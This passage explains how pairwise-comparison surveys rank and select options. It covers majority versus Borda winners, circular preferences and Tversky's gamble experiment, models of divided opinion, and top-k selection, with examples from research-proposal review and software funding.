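A ranking can come out the same every time and still hide a deep split among respondents. If a city's residents fall into two camps, two random halves of the respondents will contain both camps in similar proportions, so their rankings will agree and the organiser has to look for the camps separately.

### How the winner can change when nobody changes their mind

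Suppose 60% of people rank three options A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Everyone always votes according to their own ranking. A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%, which makes it the majority winner (or Condorcet winner), an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. B beats C unanimously.

Yet if the survey shows the three pairs equally often, B comes first. B gets 40% of the votes against A and 100% against C, or 70% overall, compared with 60% for A and 20% for C. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry strengths are 4.69 for B, 3.46 for A and 1 for C, so B leads A by 53 points on the Elo scale.

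These strengths imply that A would get only 42% of the votes against B, but it gets 60%. The fit is poor because B always beats C, yet B and C do equally well against A, and no set of strengths can reproduce both results.

If the organiser removes C from the list, A leads B by 60% to 40%. Adding options can also change the winner. Adding a slightly worse copy of B to the original list raises B's win share to 80%. Adding a slightly worse copy of A instead raises A's win share to 73% and lowers B's to 60%. In a wiki survey, people could exploit this by proposing weaker versions of their favourite idea.

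The sampling plan also matters. In the table, A against B and A against C get 300 votes each, while the number of votes on B against C varies.

| Votes on B against C | Win share, A | Win share, B | Win share, C | Bradley-Terry leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 60% | 70% | 20% | B, by 53 points |
| 150 | 60% | 60% | 27% | B, by 18 points |
| 100 | 60% | 55% | 30% | A and B tie |
| 30 | 60% | 45% | 36% | A, by 41 points |
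| 0 | 60% | 40% | 40% | A, by 70 points |

In the last row, B and C have the same score even though everyone prefers B to C, because both lost to A by the same margin and were never compared with each other.

An adaptive plan could produce the lower rows without anyone intending it. Such plans favour close pairs, so they would soon stop showing B against C, which always has the same result. The organiser would then announce A as the winner, although B would have won if all pairs had been shown equally often.

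If every pair has a reasonable number of votes, the organiser can correct for uneven sampling by averaging each option's vote shares across its opponents, giving each opponent equal weight. B then gets 70% in each of the first four rows. But the result still depends on which options are on the list.

### Borda winners and majority winners

The Borda count is a voting rule in which voters rank the options, and each option gets one point from a voter for every option that voter ranks below it. With 100 voters, A gets two points from each of 60 voters, for a total of 120. B gets 140 and C gets 40. Dividing these totals by 200, the most points an option could get, gives the win shares of 60%, 70% and 20%.

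Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count even when people disagree, provided that all pairs are equally likely to appear and there are unlimited votes. This is close to Zermelo's result for chess tournaments in which everyone plays everyone equally often. They were studying the choices that developers use to train chatbots. These data usually leave out things that affected people's answers, such as who was answering or which criterion they had in mind, which they call hidden context.

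There is a good case for choosing B in the example, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of people rank A last. A Borda-like ranking also needs fewer votes, because each option's win share pools all its comparisons. Finding a majority winner requires a reliable result for every pair that could affect the outcome, and such a winner may not exist.

One argument for choosing A is that 60% of people prefer it to B. They may object if the organiser picks B because of how it did against an option that nobody ranks first. Another is that adding or removing losing options can't change the majority winner.

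Borda-like scores also reward some dishonest answers. A's supporters can hurt B by choosing C whenever they compare B with C. If just over a third of them do this, B's win share falls below 60% and A comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people who judge chatbots' answers have the same incentive to misreport their preferences. Lying about B and C wouldn't affect A's status as the majority winner, though majority rules can be manipulated in other ways.

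Neither rule takes into account how much people care. In both cases in the table below, people have the same rankings as before and cast the same votes.

| | Value of A, B, C to the 60% | Value of A, B, C to the 40% | Average value of A | Average value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 10, 9, 0 | 0, 10, 9 | 6 | 9.4 |
| Case 2 | 10, 1, 0 | 0, 10, 9 | 6 | 4.6 |

B is better on average in the first case and A in the second, but the organiser can't tell from the votes which case is true. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average values from such choices, even with unlimited votes. Bradley-Terry recovers this order if opinions vary around the average in the same way for every option, but it can fail badly when a minority cares much more than the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a chatbot that advises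 students on college admissions, most of them from well-off families. The well-off students slightly prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, even though the students who need the grant lose far more than the others gain.

An organiser who has to pick a single winner can use the scores to choose about five finalists and then show every pair of finalists equally often. Five finalists make ten pairs. About 100 votes on a pair are usually enough to confirm a 60% to 40% lead, and about 400 to confirm 55% to 45%. If the majority winner is not the option with the highest score, the organiser should report both.

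Another option is to find the order that contradicts the fewest votes. If 100 people vote on all three pairs in the example, the order A, B, C contradicts 80 of the 300 votes and the order B, A, C contradicts 100. The order with the fewest contradictions always puts the majority winner first, if there is one. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) describes a way to search for such an order by gradually adjusting scores, as in a Bradley-Terry fit. Its example has five voters who split in the same way as the two blocs here, and Elo again puts the majority winner second.

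### Three sources of circular majorities

A small change to the example removes the majority winner. Suppose 35% of people rank the options A, B, C, 40% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. A beats B with 60% of the votes, B beats C with 75%, and C beats A with 65%. The majority preferences form a circle even though each person's preferences are transitive. The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

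Noise can also create a circle. If people chose at random in each of the three pairs, the majorities would form a circle one time in four. A circle that depends on votes as close as 31 to 29 is therefore weak evidence that the group's preferences are circular.

The third possible source is people whose own preferences are circular, which the vote shares sometimes reveal. Someone with a transitive ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A". In a group of such people, the shares agreeing with each statement can't add up to more than 200%, however much the group disagrees. The shares above add up to exactly 200%. If they were 80% each, the total would be 240%, which would mean at least 40% of people gave circular answers. Random mistakes wouldn't explain this, since they pull each share towards 50% and the total towards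 150%.

A total below 200% doesn't rule out that some people have circular preferences, because other people's votes may hide them. A more direct test is to show the same people all three pairs and repeat the questions later. If almost everyone gives transitive answers, the circle comes from disagreement between people. If individuals give circular answers that change between sessions, noise is the likely cause. If someone keeps giving the same circular answers, that person's preferences may be circular.

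Counting circular sets of three is less useful because a single reversed choice can create one set or many. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine someone whose choices between pairs of 102 items all fit one ranking, except for one reversed pair. If the two items are two places apart in the ranking, the reversal creates one circular set of three. If they are the top and bottom items, it creates 100.

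### Tversky's experiment and the dispute about it

The best-known evidence for circular preferences in individuals comes from an experiment that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969. He used five gambles in which a higher chance of winning came with a smaller prize. In Regenwetter and colleagues' version, which updated the prizes to 2007 dollars, the first gamble offered a 7 in 24 chance of $28.00, the second an 8 in 24 chance of $26.60, and so on to an 11 in 24 chance of $22.40.

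When the chances of winning two neighbouring gambles differ by only 1 in 24, people may ignore the odds and choose the gamble with the larger prize. They then prefer the first gamble to the second, the second to the third, and so on. But the chances of winning the first and last gambles differ by 4 in 24, which is harder to ignore, so the same people may prefer the last gamble to the first, making their preferences circular.

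Tversky gave 18 volunteers a preliminary test, picked the eight who showed this pattern, and had them choose between every pair of gambles 20 times. He treated each person's repeated answers like votes and checked whether the majorities formed a circle. By his calculations, the circles were statistically significant for five of the eight. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne found an error in his statistical test and reduced the number to one. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports that more accurate methods give three.

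Regenwetter and colleagues also raised the more basic objection that one person's majorities can be circular for the same reason as a group's. They describe a professor who always meets her student at whichever of three places is closest to where she is teaching that day. She teaches in a different building on each of Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Over many weeks, her choices between pairs of places form a circle, with each majority two to one, even though her ranking on any given day is transitive.

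They therefore tested whether each person's choices broke the 200% limit, which no mixture of transitive rankings can do. Only one of Tversky's eight participants broke it by more than chance could easily explain. Regenwetter and colleagues then ran a new experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Again only one student broke the limit significantly, but did so in two of the three sets, which suggests that this student's preferences may really have been circular. However, 18 students and three sets make 54 tests, and at the 5% level we would expect two or three significant results by chance.

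Ranyard and colleagues reached a less reassuring conclusion when they reanalysed data from Tversky's experiment and four later versions of it, with 116 participants in total. They tested models in which people compare the gambles' odds and prizes directly instead of valuing each gamble separately. For 27 people, the best-supported model breaks the 200% limit. For another 15, the best-supported model produces circular majorities but stays within the limit, so shifting transitive preferences could also explain their choices.

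Two of the five studies had selected people who seemed likely to give circular answers. In the other three, a model that breaks the limit best described 20 of 77 people (26%), so only a minority showed evidence of circular preferences, even with gambles designed to produce them. Circles are probably rarer in most surveys. In the study of causes of death described earlier, for example, the median person gave transitive answers to 17 of 18 sets of three.

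Organisers should be more careful if their options resemble Tversky's gambles. If each of five parks is slightly larger and more expensive than the last, respondents may ignore small differences in cost but react strongly to large ones. This can make their preferences circular, which a single score for each park can't represent. If the circle involves the leading options, organisers can report them as tied.

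### Ranking known groups separately

The simplest way to deal with disagreement is to fit a separate ranking for each group. In the two-bloc example, A would come first in one ranking and B in the other, so the organiser could see that the overall winner depends on how the two rankings are combined.

Smaller groups give less precise scores, and some differences will appear by chance. Even if two groups think alike, about five of 91 options will differ significantly at the 5% level. The organiser should therefore choose the groups before seeing the results, and check whether their rankings differ more than those of random groups of the same size.

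This works only if the organiser knows what divides people. A survey may record age and neighbourhood when the real division is between people who drive to work and people who don't.

### Giving every respondent their own scores

The model that Salganik and Levy used for their wiki surveys gives each respondent a separate score for each idea. It is a hierarchical version of the Thurstone model, which means that it estimates individual scores and group averages together:

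P(respondent j chooses a over b) = Φ(θ_ja − θ_jb), with θ_jk ~ Normal(μ_k, 1)

Here θ_jk is how much respondent j values idea k, and μ_k is the average value of idea k across respondents. The New York data produced 1,397 × 269 = 375,793 individual scores from 26,604 votes, or about 14 scores per vote. Most of these scores therefore depend on the assumption in the second part of the formula that opinions of each idea follow a bell curve around its average.

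The two-bloc example breaks this assumption, since opinions of A are split between first and last place. Salganik and Levy suspect that the assumed distribution of opinions is the most likely source of problems. They varied the width of the bell curve from half to twice its usual value and got essentially the same results, but this doesn't test whether opinions follow a bell curve.

The model also treats a person's opinions of different ideas as unrelated, apart from what the averages explain. A vote for bike lanes, for example, doesn't raise the model's estimate of how much that person would like bike racks. The model is therefore poorly suited to finding groups with similar opinions when each person has seen only a few ideas. Salganik and Levy suggest adding characteristics of the respondents and the ideas to the model.

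Their final score is an idea's chance of beating a random rival. This is much like a Borda count, so the model would still tend to put B first in the two-bloc example. The model reduces the effects of uneven sampling and heavy voters, but it doesn't settle whether the Borda winner or the majority winner should come first.

The organiser can look for camps directly by fitting a mixture model. The model might assume two groups of respondents, each with its own Bradley-Terry strengths, without specifying who belongs to which. The software starts with a guess, calculates how likely each person is to belong to each group, refits the strengths using those probabilities, and repeats the last two steps until the results settle. The organiser can choose the number of groups by checking which number best predicts votes left out of the fit. Two groups in the output don't prove that there are two distinct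 camps, because the model will also divide a population whose opinions vary gradually.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) uses a more flexible model that describes each item by a small number of hidden features and lets each user value those features differently. The method draws on what users have in common to help fill gaps in their individual rankings, and it can also combine the results into one ranking for everyone.

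### What anonymous votes can reveal

All these models require a record of which votes came from the same person. Without one, the vote totals may still show some signs of disagreement. In the two-bloc example, A gets 60% against both B and C, although everyone prefers B to C. If people agreed about A, it should do much better against C than against B, so its equal vote shares suggest that people are divided about A.

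Distributional preference learning, a method from Siththaranjan and colleagues, uses this kind of clue to estimate a range of values for each option instead of a single score. One version gives every option its own average and spread, much as Thurstone did for his list of crimes. With a very wide spread for A, this version can reproduce all three vote shares in the example almost exactly. A then has the highest average but ranks last if the organiser judges each option by the bottom end of its range, so the choice between A and B still depends on what the organiser wants from a winner.

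They tested the method on choices between chatbot answers. People chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, but the combined data didn't record which criterion they had used. The average values accounted for 89% of the estimated variation when the model used only the helpfulness choices, 77% when it used only the harmlessness choices, and 53% when it used both. The lower figure for the combined data indicated that something affecting people's choices hadn't been recorded.

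The researchers also tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary model trained on both sets of choices rated the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. A model that estimated a range for each answer and ranked answers by the bottom of their ranges did so 13% of the time. It was almost as good at identifying helpful answers (66% against 68%).

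A wide range shows only that votes on an option are hard to predict. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that anonymous votes between two options show the overall balance of preference but not what causes the disagreement, however many votes there are. The votes from the two blocs would look the same if every respondent ranked the options A, B, C on 60% of days and B, C, A on the rest.

### What a second answer from each person adds

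Suppose half of a population ranks three options A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50-50, just as it would if everyone tossed a coin. Asking each person to compare both A with B and B with C reveals the difference.

| Answers from one person | Two opposed camps | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C | 50% | 25% |
| A over B, C over B | 0% | 25% |
| B over A, B over C | 0% | 25% |
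| B over A, C over B | 50% | 25% |

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. One comparison per person is enough to find a population's average preferences but not how widely preferences vary. Two per person are enough, in principle, to identify the whole distribution.

The proof relies on strong assumptions. Each option has known features, such as a park's size, cost and distance. Each person gives every feature a weight and values an option at the weighted sum of its features. The organiser can find a pair of options that differ in any chosen combination of features, and can draw as many people as needed at random from the population. People may make random mistakes, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

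With random pairs, the organiser can simply subtract the rejected option's features from the chosen option's for each vote, then average the differences. The result is proportional to the population's average weights. This doesn't contradict Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof that choices can't always reveal average values, because Ge and colleagues add assumptions about how people value options. They also put everyone's weights on the same overall scale, so nobody counts as caring more than anyone else. The calculation therefore leaves out the strong feelings of the low-income students in the college example.

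Identifying the whole distribution may also take an impractical number of people, even where it is possible in principle. The number needed to estimate the average and the spread grows only slightly faster than the number of features. Finding out whether preferences are also lopsided may take many more people. If each person makes two comparisons, Ge and colleagues' upper limit on the number needed grows with roughly the eleventh power of the number of features, so doubling the features multiplies the limit by up to about 2,000. If each person makes three, the limit grows with roughly the square of the number of features.

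They found that a single question about whether someone strongly prefers one option could replace the two comparisons. But this assumes that everyone means the same thing by "strongly", which brings back one of the problems with rating scales.

The theorem doesn't directly cover an ordinary list of ideas, because a city can't produce a pair of ideas for every combination of features. But an organiser can still make a table like the one above for any two pairs. This requires showing many respondents both pairs and storing each respondent's votes under a random identifier, so that one person's answers can be linked.

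## Choosing a subset from the ranking

After ranking the options, the organiser has to decide how many to select and whether to take them strictly from the top. The number usually comes from outside the survey, such as from a budget, because the scores have no zero point that separates good options from bad ones. The simplest rule is to take the top k options, where k is the number of places.

### How the gap at the cut-off sets the difficulty

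If an organiser wants ten options, a ranking error changes the selection only if it moves an option across the cut-off between 10th and 11th place. Swapping the first and second options, or the 40th and 41st, has no effect.

Suppose the tenth-best option has a true win share of 52%, the eleventh has 50%, and each has had 100 comparisons. Each measured share has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the gap between them has a standard error of about 7 points, over three times the true gap. The eleventh option will rank higher than the tenth about 39% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take about 3,400 comparisons of each option. If the tenth option's true share were 60%, the eleventh would rank higher only 8% of the time with 100 comparisons each.

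A close cut-off is expensive to settle, but a mistake there also costs little, since it replaces a 52% option with a 50% one.

Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved a general result for surveys that choose pairs at random and compare each of n options about m times. The k options with the most wins are almost certainly the true top k if the win shares at ranks k and k + 1 differ by at least 8√(ln n / m). If the organiser knows only that the gap is at least a seventh of √(ln n / m), no method can guarantee more than a six-in-seven chance of finding the true top k.

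For the veterinary survey, with 91 characteristics and about 990 comparisons of each, these two limits are 54 points and 1 point. The theorem is therefore more useful for understanding how the difficulty changes than for deciding how many votes to collect. Halving the gap quadruples the votes needed, while a longer list adds little to the number needed per option.

The proof doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model or transitive preferences. The "true top k" are the options most likely to beat a random rival, as in a Borda count. In simulations with 500 options and large enough gaps, counting wins always found the right 125, even when two groups had opposite preferences. An algorithm that relied on the Bradley-Terry model often failed in that case. But these simulations compared every pair equally often, and counting wins can give the wrong ranking when some options face weaker opponents.

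When the Bradley-Terry model does hold, *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking* (2017) shows that the total number of votes needed grows with n log n divided by the square of the gap in scores. This applies to both penalized maximum likelihood and spectral methods, such as the Markov chain ranking described earlier. *Partial Recovery for Top-k Ranking* (2020) shows that maximum likelihood needs the fewest votes possible, while the spectral method needs more by a constant factor.

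Choosing a subset takes far fewer votes if the organiser can accept a few mistakes. Shah and Wainwright show that if up to two of the ten selected options may be wrong, the number of votes needed depends on the gap between ranks 8 and 13 instead of the gap between ranks 10 and 11. If neighbouring options are 1 point apart, the gap grows from 1 point to 5, and the organiser needs about a twenty-fifth as many votes.

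### Reporting which places are settled

A list of ten winners doesn't show which places are in doubt. *Low Rank for Rank* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) sorts options into three groups: confidently in the top k, confidently outside it, and undecided. The chosen confidence level, such as 95%, applies to all the claims together.

*Differentially Private Statistical Inference for Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes a simple way to turn score gaps into ranks. For each option, the organiser counts how many others are clearly above it (a) and how many are clearly below it (b). If there are n options in total, its rank must be between a + 1 and n − b.

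Suppose an organiser wants to choose three of eight options and spreads 1,600 votes evenly over the pairs, so that each option appears in 400 comparisons. The gap between two options' win shares has a standard error of about 3.8 percentage points. With 28 gaps to test, the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors would produce too many false differences. A threshold of about 3 standard errors, or 11.5 points, keeps the chance of any false difference to about 5%.

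| Option | Win share | Clearly above it | Clearly below it | Possible ranks | Top three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0 | 6 | 1–2 | In |
| B | 64% | 0 | 5 | 1–3 | In |
| C | 55% | 1 | 3 | 2–5 | Undecided |
| D | 52% | 2 | 2 | 3–6 | Undecided |
| E | 48% | 2 | 1 | 3–7 | Undecided |
| F | 42% | 3 | 0 | 4–8 | Out |
| G | 37% | 4 | 0 | 5–8 | Out |
| H | 32% | 5 | 0 | 6–8 | Out |

A and B are selected, and C, D and E are candidates for the one remaining place. In a real survey, the organiser can use the bootstrap to set the threshold. In each round, the organiser measures how many standard errors each gap has moved from its original value and records the largest movement. The threshold is the 95th percentile of these largest movements.

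Another check is to find the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the selection. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) points out that this requires looking only at pairs with one option on each side of the cut-off. In the example, removing 12 of the 1,600 votes, all for C over D, would leave C and D tied for third place.

### Spending more votes near the cut-off

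The organiser can now leave the settled options alone and collect more votes on C, D and E. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons*, describe an existing method called SEEKS that automates this:

1. Pick an option that seems close to the k-th place.
2. Compare the other options with it.
3. Accept those that are clearly better and drop those that are clearly worse.
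4. Repeat with the rest until the places are full or only enough options remain to fill them.

Goldberger and Rudi's algorithm looks for the swap across the cut-off with the least evidence against it, and favours comparisons that would help rule it out. It stops when every such swap would fit the votes much worse than the current selection does. In their simulations, with an allowed error rate of 1%, both it and SEEKS found the right set every time. The new algorithm needed fewer comparisons when scores were scattered at random over a fixed range. On long lists with evenly spaced scores, its stopping rule became too strict and SEEKS could need fewer comparisons.

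*The Pairwise Paradigm*, an essay by an advocate of pairwise funding, recommends asking voters to compare uncertain pairs anywhere in the list. This suits an organiser who will give every option some money. It is less efficient for one who only needs the top ten, because some votes go to questions such as whether the 70th option beats the 71st.

The organiser should fix the stopping rule in advance. Someone who checks ordinary 95% intervals after each batch of votes, and stops as soon as C and D separate, will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

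The choice of opponents also affects what the new votes measure. If C, D and E face random opponents from the whole list, the new votes measure the same thing as the old ones. If they face only each other, the votes show which of the three wins head to head. When people disagree, that may not be the option that does best against the whole list. If the votes run out before the result is clear, the organiser can fill the last place based on cost, variety or a random draw.

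### Why selected options tend to score lower the next time

An option can reach the top ten because it is good, because it was lucky, or both. Choosing the highest-scoring options therefore favors lucky ones, and their scores will tend to fall in a second survey because the luck doesn't carry over. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose the true win shares of 91 options average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and 1,000 votes give each option about 22 comparisons. Chance adds an error of about 11 points to each measured share. The ten options with the highest measured shares will average about 75%, but only about 62% in a new survey. With 990 comparisons per option, the drop would be less than a point. In a wiki survey, the drop is likely to be largest for ideas that were added late and have few votes.

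An organiser who doesn't expect the winners' scores to fall in a later round may conclude that the public has lost interest in them. The exaggeration also makes a first-round score a poor forecast of how popular an option will be once the city builds it. A prior reduces the exaggeration, but a cleaner solution is to run a second round on the selected options and report the result from the new votes alone.

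### Why the best options may not make the best set

A pairwise survey measures each option separately, but the value of an option often depends on what else the organiser selects. A second swimming pool on the same street adds little to the first, while bike lanes and bike parking may be worth more together than apart.

The most common problem is near-duplicates, which can take several of the top places. An organiser with a short list can find them by reading it. For longer texts, Ding and colleagues used an AI model that turns each proposal into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for proposals with similar content. Among applications to a neutron research facility, the closest match between two rounds was a proposal and its revised version, and the closest match within one round was two proposals on the same topic by different scientists. A person should still check the matches, since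 two similar proposals may be worth funding for different reasons.

To find out which options work well together, the organiser can ask people to choose between two bundles of options instead of two single options. This is practical for a shortlist, since ten finalists make only 120 bundles of three. Choosing ten from 91 options would give more than six trillion bundles.

Even without duplicates, the top options may all suit the same people. Suppose 60% of people prefer each of A1, A2 and A3 to each of B1, B2 and B3, and the other 40% prefer every B option to every A option. Opinion is evenly divided among the A options and among the B options. Each A option gets 60% of the votes against each B option and 50% against each of the other A options, so its win share is (3 × 60% + 2 × 50%) / 5 = 56%. Each B option gets 44%. Choosing the top three therefore selects only A options, and 40% of people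 get none of the options they prefer.

The table compares choosing the top three options with three other rules. For the last rule, each A option costs $60,000, each B option costs $20,000, and the budget is $100,000.

| Rule | Selection | What the organiser needs besides the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Top three | A1, A2, A3 | Nothing |
| Greatest reach | One A and one B, with one place left over | Which options each person would accept |
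| At most two of one kind | A1, A2, B1 | Categories |
| Work down the list within the budget | A1, B1, B2 | Costs |

Market researchers call the reach rule TURF, for total unduplicated reach and frequency, and use it to choose, for example, which yoghurt flavours a shop should stock. A person counts as reached if at least one selected product appeals to them, and the aim is to reach as many people as possible. Software can test every set of a given size, or add one product at a time, always choosing the one that reaches the most new people. The one-at-a-time method is quick and always achieves at least 63% of the best possible reach.

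TURF needs a separate question, such as "Would you buy this?", because someone who chooses strawberry over lemon may not want either. TURF also gives no credit for a second product that the same person likes. If the split were 95% to 5%, it would still choose one option for the small group before a second one for the large group. That makes sense for yoghurt, where most people buy one or two flavours, but less sense for parks that everyone pays for.

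A limit on each category is easier to explain and needs no extra survey, but its result depends on who draws the categories. If the organiser files A1 under "sport" and A2 and A3 under "music", the limit no longer prevents all three from being selected.

Dividing each option's score by its cost is not a reliable way to compare value for money, because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. A $2 million project with a score of 1 and a $1 million project with a score of 0.5 have equal ratios. If every score were 1 higher, the ratios would be 1 and 1.5, and the cheaper project would look much better. The organiser can avoid this problem by making the options cost the same, for example by asking people to choose between one large playground and three small ones. Ratio questions also work if respondents can give meaningful amounts.

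### Giving large minorities a place

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for cases like the one with the A and B options. A selection of k options is locally stable if there is no rejected option that more than 1/k of the people prefer to all k selected ones. The idea is that with three places, any group of more than a third of the people that agrees on a better option has a claim to one of the places.

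A1, A2 and A3 fail this test because 40% of people prefer B1 to all three, which is over the 33% limit. A1, A2 and B1 pass, since the largest groups that would object are the 20% who like A3 best and the 20% who prefer B2 to B1. If the split were 95% to 5%, A1, A2 and A3 would pass, so unlike TURF, the rule doesn't reserve places for very small groups.

An organiser can't tell from vote totals alone whether a selection passes. Haghtalab and colleagues describe two populations that choose among six AI models and produce the same vote share on every pair. In one, 60% of people rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them from f to a, so selecting the top three, a, b and c, leaves out the 40%. In the other, everyone's favourite is a, b or c. A Bradley-Terry fit gives both populations the same ranking, so the organiser needs several linked answers from each person to tell the populations apart.

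Their algorithm fills the places in rounds:

1. It builds a lottery over small sets of options that is roughly stable for the people not yet satisfied.
2. It adds the set from this lottery that leaves the fewest people unsatisfied. A person counts as satisfied if their favourite in the set is at least as good as their favourite in roughly a quarter of the lottery's sets.
3. It repeats this for the people who are still unsatisfied, with a set about half as large each time.

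Each person answers a number of comparisons roughly proportional to k, the number of places in the selection. Haghtalab and colleagues proved that, with high probability, no rejected option is preferred to the whole selection by more than about 16/k of the people. This is a weak guarantee, because the limit falls below 100% only when there are more than about 16 places.

A leaderboard needs to be stable at every cut-off, since some readers look at the top three and others at the top ten. One method joins selections of doubling size into a ranking, which weakens the guarantee by another factor of four. Another method adds one option at a time, choosing each for the people who are still unsatisfied. It has no comparable guarantee but did slightly better in tests.

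The algorithms performed far better in simulations than the proofs guarantee. Haghtalab and colleagues used votes from Arena to create simulated users with 20 different kinds of tasks, then ranked 20 AI models. When users with the same kind of task largely agreed, the Bradley-Terry top four and top five both failed the stability test. With more varied users, only the top five failed, and with very varied users, every Bradley-Terry cut-off passed. Both new rankings passed at every cut-off. But the simulated users always answered consistently. The algorithms also choose each person's questions as they go, so organisers can't apply them to votes they already have.

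An organiser with a few finalists can run the test directly. Each respondent picks their favourite of the selected options, then compares it with each rejected finalist. With three options selected from six finalists, this takes two questions to find the favourite and three to compare it with the rejected options. The organiser then only has to count how many people prefer each rejected option to their favourite.

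A single selection isn't always necessary, since a library, for example, can recommend different books to different readers. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives conditions for finding one user's top k as well as the top k for the average. The accuracy of each user's list depends on the gap at that user's own cut-off, so personal lists can be wrong even when the average list is accurate.

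### Combining a frequency ranking with a desirability ranking

An organiser who has asked both how often options happen and how good they are has two rankings to combine. Adding the scores works poorly because the two surveys have different scales. The scores with the wider spread would dominate the total, even if their spread was wider only because people found that question easier.

A clearer rule is to drop the options that fall below a minimum on one ranking, then order the rest by the other. The options in the earlier example, from most to least valuable per occasion, were a yearly reunion, 30 dinners, 20 films and a daily coffee. An organiser who wants two good and reasonably common options could drop the least common, the reunion, and choose the best two of the rest, the dinners and the films.

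Dinner and film contribute 400 points a year in total, less than the 665 from coffee and dinner. The two-step rule is for cases where one quality matters only up to a point. For example, a phrasebook might include only phrases that travellers need reasonably often, then put the most useful ones first.

The minimum should apply to the quality an option needs to be worth considering. For a list of habits to encourage, that quality is desirability rather than frequency, because a common habit may be harmful. A minimum on frequency is dangerous when rare events matter a great deal. For example, it would remove resuscitation from a first-aid course. The organiser should therefore check what the rule excludes before applying it.

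Real counts, such as how often people use a service, are better than a frequency ranking when they exist. A minimum of "at least once a month" means the same thing whatever else is on the list, unlike "in the top half for frequency". A minimum taken from a ranking is another cut-off, with its own undecided options.

### Ranking research proposals

Ding and colleagues tested pairwise selection on past applications to the Spallation Neutron Source, a research facility in Tennessee that receives more than 500 proposals per round. Normally, up to three experts score each proposal and each expert reads up to nine, so most proposals don't share the same judges. The researchers had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compare every pair of proposals for the same instrument and round, across three instruments and 20 rounds. They didn't use the results for real decisions.

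The correlation between the AI and expert rankings ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 and was typically about 0.6. If the facility accepts 40% of proposals and both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.6 means that switching from one ranking to the other would change about a third of the accepted proposals.

Ding and colleagues also checked which ranking better predicted publications, using a measure on which a random order would average 0.5. For one instrument, the AI ranking scored 0.48 and the experts' 0.47; for another, the AI scored 0.54 and the experts 0.51. They conclude that the AI was no worse than the experts at spotting proposals likely to lead to publications, which is true, but neither did clearly better than chance. The test also couldn't show what either ranking would have missed, because rejected proposals never produced an experiment.

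Ding and colleagues estimate that for 30 to 70 proposals, comparing every pair with AI costs between 1/823 and 1/346 as much as the expert reviews. A facility could therefore use the AI ranking as a second opinion and ask experts to look again at proposals that the two rankings place far apart.

### Dividing money between software projects

Several online communities have used pairwise comparisons to fund free software, including Optimism, a blockchain network that rewards projects for past contributions. The makers of the voting tool Pairwise say that members used it to allocate 2.66 million of the 3.5 million Optimism tokens in one funding round. According to *The Pairwise Paradigm*, participants in an earlier round found the tool engaging and helpful for discovering projects, but struggled because they could not set the amounts themselves.

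To save votes, the tool's developers also devised a method where people first give each project one to five stars, then compare only projects with the same number of stars. With five equal groups, this removes about 80% of the pairs. But if the cut-off falls between two groups, no project above it is compared with one below it, so the selection depends entirely on the stars.

In Deep Funding, an experiment in funding the software that the Ethereum blockchain relies on, competitors, often using AI, propose how to divide the money among all the projects. Jurors compare pairs of projects, and their answers determine which proposal is best. This lets a few hundred judgements guide decisions about thousands of projects, but the result can't be better than the best proposal.

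*Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* describes a later round with $350,000 to distribute. The winning model from a trial picked the top 80 of 201 new candidates, and the organisers removed those that were inactive or didn't fit the theme, which left 53. They added 44 projects from the trial without further checks, along with their own project, making 98 in total. Traders bet on how jurors would value the projects, and the market prices set each project's share of the money.

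Several things went wrong with the jurors' judgements:

- **Exaggerated ratios.** Jurors also said how many times more valuable the better project was. *Lessons from Building Verdict*, by the developer of a newer jury website, reports a median answer of 5, while the division that best fitted all the answers implied a median ratio of only 1.8. One juror rated the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as the code editor Remix, and the fit then gave Solidity about 25% of the money.
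- **Disagreement.** *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025) found that two jurors agreed on the better project 63% of the time for Ethereum's main projects and 89% of the time for a more varied list. The analysis presents pairwise voting as ready for wider use. But the 63% comes from 60 pairs, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 51% to 75%, and 50% would be pure chance.
- **Too few votes.** Gasquez, in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, counted 407 comparisons covering 47 projects in the data that competitors received. Only one juror had seen 78.5% of the compared pairs.
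- **Unclear units.** The options were code repositories, and some teams divide their work among several. Grow the Pie had three, none of which qualified alone. If the shares are too equal, on the other hand, a team can gain by splitting one project into many.

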